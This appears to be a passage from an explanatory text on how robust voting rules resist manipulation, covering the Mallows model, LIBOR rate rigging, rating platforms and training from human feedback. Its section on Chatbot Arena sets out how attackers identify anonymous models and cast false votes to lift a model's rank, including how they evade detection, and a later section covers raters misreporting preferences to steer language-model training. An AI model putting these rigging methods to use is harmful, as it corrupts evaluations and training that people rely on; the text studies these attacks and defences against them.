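A single corrupted ballot can change the estimate. If an adversary replaces one of the four A, B, C ballots with B, C, A, the order with the fewest disagreements becomes B, C, A, which moves A from first place to last.

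Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, reversed Condorcet's question by asking which existing rules are maximum-likelihood estimators under some model of voters' errors. They required votes to be independent and to follow the same distribution, because without these conditions every rule qualifies.

Every scoring rule picks the most likely winner under some model of how voters fill in their ballots. Suppose the probability of a ballot is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives the true winner. Multiplying over all ballots gives 2 raised to that candidate's total score, so the most likely winner is the candidate with the highest score. For the Borda count with three candidates, voters under this model put the true winner first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. Stating the model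 lets people judge whether it is plausible for the voters in question.

Conitzer and Sandholm have a simple test for ruling out other rules. If an outcome is the most likely one given each of two groups of ballots, it must also be the most likely given both groups together, because the likelihoods multiply. Instant runoff fails this test as a way of estimating the winner:

- In one group, three voters submit C, A, B, four submit A, B, C and six submit B, A, C. C goes out first, and A beats B by 7 to 6.
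- In the other group, B and C swap places on every ballot, so A wins again.
- In the combined election, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A goes out first.

Instant runoff is nevertheless a maximum-likelihood estimate of the full ranking, if the order of elimination counts as the ranking. Several rules based on head-to-head contests are not maximum-likelihood estimates of either the winner or the ranking. One of them, Minimax, was among the hardest rules to manipulate in the experiments by Holliday and colleagues.

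### A robust estimate for the Mallows model

With few candidates and many voters, one ballot can change the Kemeny ranking only in a close contest. With many candidates, a coalition can distort the ranking much more, because each of its ballots affects a very large number of pairs of candidates.

Suppose a website combines its users' rankings of 9,000 films, and honest rankings follow a Mallows model with φ = 0.999. In an honest ranking, a typical film is about 1,000 places from its true position. Honest users put two films that are 149 places apart in the right order only 52.5 per cent of the time, and do worse with films that are closer together. A coalition that controls 5 per cent of the rankings submits the true order, but reverses the first 150 films, the next 150, and so on. This outvotes the honest users on every pair within each block, so Kemeny's rule reverses every block, and the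 average film moves 75 places. Discarding the most unusual rankings would not help, because the false rankings are closer to the truth than the honest ones.

Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, designed a rule that limits this kind of damage under strong contamination, in which the coalition sees every honest ballot before acting. They measure error by squaring the number of places each candidate has moved, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If a coalition controls a fraction ε of the ballots, with ε below 0.1, and there are enough voters, the error is at most a constant times

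ε log(1/ε)/(1 − φ)

The bound does not depend on the number of candidates. In the film example, it is about 150 times the unspecified constant, while the error under Kemeny's rule is about 8,200.

No voting rule can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor and the logarithmic factor. Liu and Moitra show that two Mallows models with the same φ differ in total variation by roughly 1 − φ times the distance between their true rankings, as long as that distance is not too large. A coalition can therefore make two true rankings indistinguishable when they are about ε/(1 − φ) apart.

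The method treats each ballot as a list of the candidates' positions, estimates the average of these lists, and sorts the candidates by the result. Spectral filtering, which removes groups of reports that err in the same direction, can estimate the average accurately only if one knows how honest ballots vary. Rankings vary in a complicated way because moving one candidate up pushes others down.

Liu and Moitra simplify the problem by comparing each ballot with the true ranking. A candidate's position on the ballot equals their true position, minus the number of better candidates the voter put below them, plus the number of worse candidates the voter put above them. In a Mallows model, each of these two counts, taken separately, is independent across candidates, which makes its variation easy to calculate.

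This requires the true ranking, which is what the method is trying to find, so it works in stages:

1. Estimate the average positions with a cruder filter, which gives a ranking with an error of order √ε/(1 − φ).
2. Use this ranking in place of the true one to calculate the two counts for every ballot. They are now only approximately independent, but the closer the ranking is to the truth, the better the approximation.
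3. Filter again using the improved estimate of how honest ballots vary, and obtain a more accurate ranking.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Each round reduces the error by a constant factor until it reaches the bound.

For m candidates and n voters, including a coalition of c people with c at most n/10, the error is at most of the order

[(c/n) log(n/c) + m/√n]/(1 − φ)

apart from further logarithmic factors in the second term. That term comes from sampling error, and the coalition's effect exceeds it only when c is larger than roughly m√n. Making it small takes a great many ballots. In the film example, the theorem calls for at least (9,000/0.05)², or about 32 billion. With ten candidates, the same formula gives 40,000.

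The method is also unnecessary when honest voters mostly agree. If 1 − φ is well above ε, a majority vote on each pair of candidates already recovers the true ranking.

A rule that withstands a tenth of the voters is compatible with the √n threshold for two reasons. First, Liu and Moitra limit how far the ranking moves, not whether the winner changes. In the film example, the film in first place could change even if the error were only 150. Second, their honest voters share a true ranking, so the evidence for it grows in proportion to n, while the winner's lead in an evenly balanced election comes from chance and grows only as √n.

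The guarantee requires every honest ballot to be an independent draw from one Mallows model, although φ need not be known. This assumption fails if voters influence one another or if two factions have different ideas of the best order. Honest voters must also rank sincerely. Liu and Moitra call the guarantee "distributional group strategy-proofness", but it only limits a coalition's effect. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, some voters could still gain by lying.

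### Voting rules as error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some symbols arrive wrong. The simplest code repeats each symbol several times, and the receiver takes the majority. A two-candidate election works the same way if one candidate is the right answer. Each vote is a copy of that answer, and the majority is right as long as fewer than half the votes are wrong, whether by mistake or on purpose.

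Ariel Procaccia, Nisarg Shah and Yair Zick extend this idea to rankings in *Voting Rules as Error-Correcting Codes* (2016). As Liu and Moitra describe it, the paper's model assumes only that the votes are close to the true ranking by some measure of distance. It does not assign probabilities to voters' errors.

The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. If the ballots are at an average distance of at most t from the true ranking, then Kemeny's ranking is within 2t of the truth. Kemeny's ranking minimises the average distance to the ballots, so that average is also at most t, and the bound follows from the triangle inequality. It holds for any pattern of errors, including one chosen by an adversary.

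The bound can be weak when honest errors are independent. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and under a Mallows model with φ = 0.5, an honest ballot gets 7.3 of them wrong on average. The bound then guarantees only that Kemeny's ranking gets at most 14 pairs wrong, however many people vote. If a tenth of the voters submit the true ranking in reverse, the average number of wrong pairs per ballot rises to 11 and the bound to 22, about as many as a random ranking gets wrong. Even with these ballots, a majority vote on each pair would recover the whole ranking from a large electorate. Honest voters order even neighbouring candidates correctly two thirds of the time, so the correct order still gets 60 per cent of all the votes.

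The weaker guarantee has an advantage if honest voters share a mistake. Suppose a misleading review has led most of them to rank two candidates in the wrong order. More votes will not correct the mistake, and Liu and Moitra's theorem no longer applies, because the ballots do not scatter around the true ranking. The bound of 2t still holds, but using it requires knowing how wrong the ballots are on average.

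## Manipulated averages and rankings in practice

### LIBOR

Contracts worth an estimated $400 trillion once depended on the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), a benchmark for the interest that large banks pay to borrow from one another. Every working day, each bank on a panel reported the rate at which it could borrow. Britain's regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), later fined several of these banks for false reports. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) to Barclays, the US dollar panel had sixteen banks until February 2011, and the day's rate was the average of the middle eight reports, with the four highest and four lowest excluded.

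Moving this trimmed mean arbitrarily far would have taken five false reports, so its breakdown point was 5/16, or 0.31. But a single bank could still move it slightly. Let x₁ to x₁₆ be the reports in ascending order. If the lowest bank reports a rate above all the others, its report drops out at the top instead of the bottom. This brings x₁₃ into the middle eight and pushes x₅ out, so the rate rises by

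(x₁₃ − x₅)/8

Once a report is high enough to be discarded, raising it further does not change the average. Barclays' derivatives traders, who made or lost money when LIBOR moved, understood that a discarded report could still help them. In February 2006, one of them asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's dollar rates for a high report and said he would like Barclays to be "kicked out" of the average.

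In *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) measured how far false reports could have moved LIBOR and Euribor, its euro-area counterpart. For each day from January 2005 to June 2012, they raised the lowest report, or the lowest few, to match the highest and recalculated the three-month rate. The table gives the average change in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

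| Benchmark | Banks on the panel in June 2012 | One false report | Three false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 | 3.47 |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

The most each bank could move the rate depended on how far apart the other banks' reports were. Three banks could move the dollar rate by 0.16 basis points on average before July 2007, but by 2.15 afterwards, when the financial crisis had spread the reports out.

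Even changes this small could be worth millions of euros. Eisl and colleagues cite Deutsche Bank's September 2008 calculation that it could gain or lose €68 million for each basis point. At that rate, the average effect of one false dollar report was worth about €31 million.

According to Eisl and colleagues, a median would have reduced the effects of manipulation by about a third, but it would not have made honesty the best strategy. The median is strategyproof when people report the outcome they want. LIBOR banks were supposed to report a fact, their borrowing cost, while their traders wanted the rate as high or as low as possible. A bank with a cost below the median could raise the median by claiming a cost above it.

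### How the banks manipulated the rate

Barclays' traders made at least 173 requests for particular dollar LIBOR reports between January 2005 and May 2009. The FSA compared 111 requests with what the bank then submitted. About 70 per cent of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14 per cent were inconsistent and the rest were unclear. One submitter said he adjusted the rates by one or two basis points. As long as a report stays among the middle eight, a one-basis-point change in it moves LIBOR by an eighth of a basis point.

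Adjustments this small are hard to detect. The highest and lowest dollar reports were 12 basis points apart on average, and most banks were in the middle group only about half the time. Eisl and colleagues concluded that manipulation was virtually impossible to prove from the reports alone. Investigators relied on emails, instant messages and recorded phone calls instead.

Euribor was the average of the middle 70 per cent of at least 40 reports, so one bank had little influence on it and traders had more reason to cooperate. A Barclays trader spent months preparing with traders at other banks to lower the three-month rate on 19 March 2007, and afterwards told one of them that "the trick is you must not do this alone".

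Traders at UBS went further. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) to UBS, which imposed a fine of £160 million, documents at least 1,900 requests about yen LIBOR. More than 1,000 of these went to brokers, who were in regular contact with other banks on the panel. UBS rewarded brokers with £15,000 a quarter and with sham trades that earned them more than £170,000 in fees. Brokers also circulated their own daily estimates of LIBOR, which some banks copied into their reports. A trader who persuaded brokers to alter these estimates could get false reports from banks that did not intend to lie.

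In June 2009, one UBS trader stood to gain $2 million for each basis point that the six-month yen rate rose. At his request, UBS raised the rate it reported from 0.72 to 0.75 per cent. If the yen rate was also an average of eight reports, this change could have raised it by up to 0.375 basis points, earning him up to $750,000.

The same trader made deals with traders at other banks that gave them a stake in moving the rate the same way. *Collusive Benchmark Rates Fixing* (Boot, Klein and Schinkel, 2017) models such a cartel, whose members adjust their investments in advance so that their interests coincide. Such deals also weaken the median's protection against coalitions, because the members who gain can pay the one who would otherwise lose by lying.

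Publishing each bank's report gave the banks another reason to lie during the financial crisis, although publishing individual scores may have made the freeski judges more honest. Journalists treated a high report as a sign that the bank was in trouble. On 29 November 2007, a Barclays employee wanted to report 5.50 per cent for one-month dollar loans, but his superiors feared bad publicity and the bank reported 5.30. Barclays believed that other banks were also reporting rates that were too low. Trimming cannot correct an error that every bank shares. If all sixteen banks subtract 20 basis points, the trimmed mean and the median both fall by 20.

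The Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) records that the last LIBOR rates appeared on 30 September 2024. The main replacements are SONIA for sterling and SOFR for dollars, which are based on actual overnight loans. By 2017, regulators were concerned that banks no longer made enough of the loans that LIBOR was meant to measure. Using real transactions makes lying more expensive, because moving the rate requires trading at unfavourable prices. Manipulation is still possible, however. Barclays' traders had already tried to influence Euribor by getting colleagues to bid for loans in the market.

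### Votes on language models

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by users' votes. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site gives each model a score under the Bradley-Terry model, in which a model with score r beats one with score s with probability

1/(1 + 10^((s − r)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time. The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, so its ranking is a maximum-likelihood estimate, as in Condorcet's approach to elections.

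A high ranking on Chatbot Arena is good publicity, which gives developers a reason to cheat. Min, Pang and colleagues simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). They treated 90 per cent of the votes as the existing record and used the rest to represent honest users voting during an attack. They added no false votes to the real site, and they had warned its operators of the threat in September 2024.

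An attacker first has to recognise the anonymous models, which a trained classifier can often do from their answers. The attacker can then vote for the chosen model whenever it appears, but the site had more than 190 models, so any one of them appeared in only about 1 per cent of comparisons. Min and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that gaining one place this way takes more than 10,000 interactions for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

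Votes on other models can help too, because all the scores depend on one another. If a rival just above the chosen model loses to a third model, the rival's score falls, and the chosen model may overtake it without being in that comparison. In an idealised test in which the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 false votes, a little over 1 per cent of the total, raised the chosen model by about ten places when the attacker used every comparison, and by about four when the attacker used only those that included the chosen model.

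The attack still raised the chosen model by five or six places when that model never appeared in a new comparison, and adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by one place at most. A more realistic test had 25 models, about 23,000 existing votes and a classifier that sometimes misidentified the models. The average gain was five places when the attacker had access to the past votes and three when the attacker knew only the published scores.

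In some cases, a few hundred false votes were enough to improve a model's rank. The √n threshold for evenly balanced elections is about 1,200 votes here. Models ranked next to each other on a long leaderboard often have nearly equal scores, so the contest between them is close to balanced.

Removing just a handful of genuine votes can also change the top places in a ranking, as the title of *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) suggests. The paper calls a leaderboard "top-k robust" at level α if removing a fraction α of the votes can never change which models are in the top k. Because there are too many sets of votes to check them all, the method estimates which votes most affect the gap between two models, removes those and recalculates the scores.

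Suppose the two leading models have met 1,000 times and one has won 505 times. If the ranking depends only on these votes, removing eleven of its wins puts the other model ahead by 495 to 494. The original lead was weak evidence that the first model was better, because a share of 50.5 per cent has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A ranking based on confidence intervals would treat the two as tied.

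Chatbot Arena's operators already looked for unusual voting patterns and discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's identity. Min and colleagues tested several further defences:

- Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed about 80 per cent of the gain from the simplest attack.
- A statistical test for users who vote differently from the crowd caught cruder attacks. Attackers who sometimes voted normally could mostly avoid detection, with little loss of effect.
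- Discarding votes in which a clear favourite lost still left the stronger attacks with gains of at least six places.

Discarding unlikely results also distorts honest data. Suppose one model beats another 75 per cent of the time, and a filter discards every defeat of a model expected to win more than 70 per cent of the time. The favourite will then win every new vote that the filter keeps.

### Items with few ratings

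Platforms that rate videos, products or scientific papers have far more items than any user can judge. Liars can therefore be a small minority overall but a majority on a particular item, and a single liar can determine the score of an item that no honest voter has rated. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) simulates a platform with 150 voters on which liars rate everything and honest voters rate about 8 per cent of the items. If 15 of the voters are liars, a typical item has 15 false ratings and about 11 honest ones, so a tenth of the voters controls the median on most items.

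Allouah and colleagues' rule, Mehestan, doesn't need an honest majority on each item. It guarantees that removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most L, a limit that the designer chooses. A group of F liars can therefore move a score by at most F × L. The rule is built on a median with an added pull towards zero. For ratings θ₁ to θₙ of one item, this regularised median is the value z that minimises

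z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θᵢ|

Each rating, however extreme, pulls the score with a force of 1, and the first term pulls it back towards zero with a force of z/L. If L = 0.1, a single rating of 5 gives a score of 0.1. Ten give a score of 1, and it takes fifty to reach 5. The ordinary median would be 5 in all three cases.

The same formula gives the most probable value under a generalised posterior with a normal prior centred on zero. It is also a generalised median, with phantoms at −nL, −(n − 2)L and so on up to nL. It is therefore strategyproof when a fixed group of people with single-peaked preferences rates one item.

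Voters also use rating scales differently. In an example from the paper, four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters rate the first three items as in column A, and the other half rate the last three as in column B. The voters all agree about the items, but their raw scores don't match.

| Item | True score | A's ratings | B's ratings | A's ratings, adjusted | B's ratings, adjusted |
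|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | none | −1/6 | none |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 2 | none | 6 | none | 7/6 |

Mehestan puts the ratings on a common scale before combining them:

1. Rescale each voter's ratings so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A's become 0, 1/3 and 1, and B's become 0, 2/3 and 1.
2. Compare how far apart voters place the items they have both rated, and stretch or shrink each voter's scale to match the others. Here both groups place items 2 and 3 the same distance apart, so nothing changes.
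3. Shift each voter's ratings up or down to match the others on shared items. B's are 1/3 lower than A's, so A's move down by 1/6 and B's move up by 1/6.
4. Take the regularised median of the adjusted ratings for each item.

The adjusted ratings now agree, and the gaps between them are proportional to the gaps between the true scores. Steps 2 and 3 average the comparisons between voters but limit extreme ones, so a liar has little influence on how the rule adjusts other people's ratings.

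The cap on each voter's effect means that the rule needs more ratings. When honest voters agree about the items and have enough of them in common, Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers the true scores, up to a change of scale, if each item has at least

(8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

ratings. In the example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1. With L = 0.1, the formula requires 1,280 ratings per item, and halving L doubles that number. Whether another rule could offer the same protection with fewer ratings is an open question.

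In the simulations with 300 items, setting L to 0.1 made the results only slightly less accurate when every voter was honest, and more accurate when some were malicious. But when voters had rated very few items, Mehestan did worse than rescaling each voter's ratings and taking medians, because voters had rated too few of the same items to be compared.

The cap applies to each account, so someone with a thousand fake accounts can have a thousand times the effect. Allouah and colleagues also leave open whether Mehestan as a whole is strategyproof. The regularised median of a single item is strategyproof, but a voter's rating of one item can also change how Mehestan scales their ratings of others.

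### Training a model from strategic raters

Developers also use people's votes to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward function to their choices, often using the Bradley-Terry model, then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to move the model toward what they want. It cites earlier work showing that standard training implicitly combines raters' preferences by the Borda count, which is easy to manipulate.

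In their model, an answer has several measurable features, and each rater gives every feature a weight. An answer's value to a rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight that rater gives it. The developer wants the highest average value across raters.

Suppose one rater has weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Answer A has features (0.5, 0.5), so it is worth 0.5 to each rater. Answer B has features (0.75, 0), so it is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second. If both are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to have weights (1, −1), A's reported total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing training method, a single strategic rater among many can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to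 anyone.

Preventing such lies completely can also make the results worse. With k raters, any strategyproof method can produce an average value as low as 1/k of the best possible. The proof treats the training method as a voting rule and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that the method must either follow one rater or always choose between the same two answers.

Suppose one of ten raters is a dictator who values answer A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, whose average value is 0.1, although B's average is almost 1. Choosing a dictator at random has the same worst case, because it can also pass over a compromise that everyone likes.

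Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this result by assuming that the trained model can vary each feature independently within a fixed range. If every feature can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the best choice is 1 for features with a positive weight and −1 for those with a negative weight. With an odd number of raters, the median weight for a feature is positive exactly when most raters' weights are positive. Using median weights therefore amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, and majority rule is strategyproof when there are only two options.

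The developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons. The proposed method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits weights to each rater's comparisons separately by maximum likelihood and finds a range of plausible weights around each estimate. It then picks the model behaviour with the best worst-case value across all sets of median weights consistent with those ranges.

Estimation errors mean that lying can still pay slightly. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the gain is at most of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the rater's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. The loss in average value is at most of order

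√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

with a similar factor in the second term. Ignoring these factors, constants and logarithms, 10 features and 100 raters make the first term about 0.32. Each rater would have to make a million comparisons to reduce the second term to the same size. With only 1,000 comparisons each, the limit on the gain from lying is already about 0.1, but the second term is 10.

The first term shrinks with more raters only if the median weight approaches the mean weight, as it does when the weights are distributed symmetrically. If 60 per cent of raters give long answers a weight of 0.1 and 40 per cent give them −1, the median is 0.1 but the mean is −0.34. The method would then favour long answers, even though shorter ones have a higher average value.

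The assumption that features can vary independently is also strong. In the example with answers A and B, an answer with features (0.75, 0.5) would have satisfied both raters. The first rater had a reason to lie only because no such answer was available.
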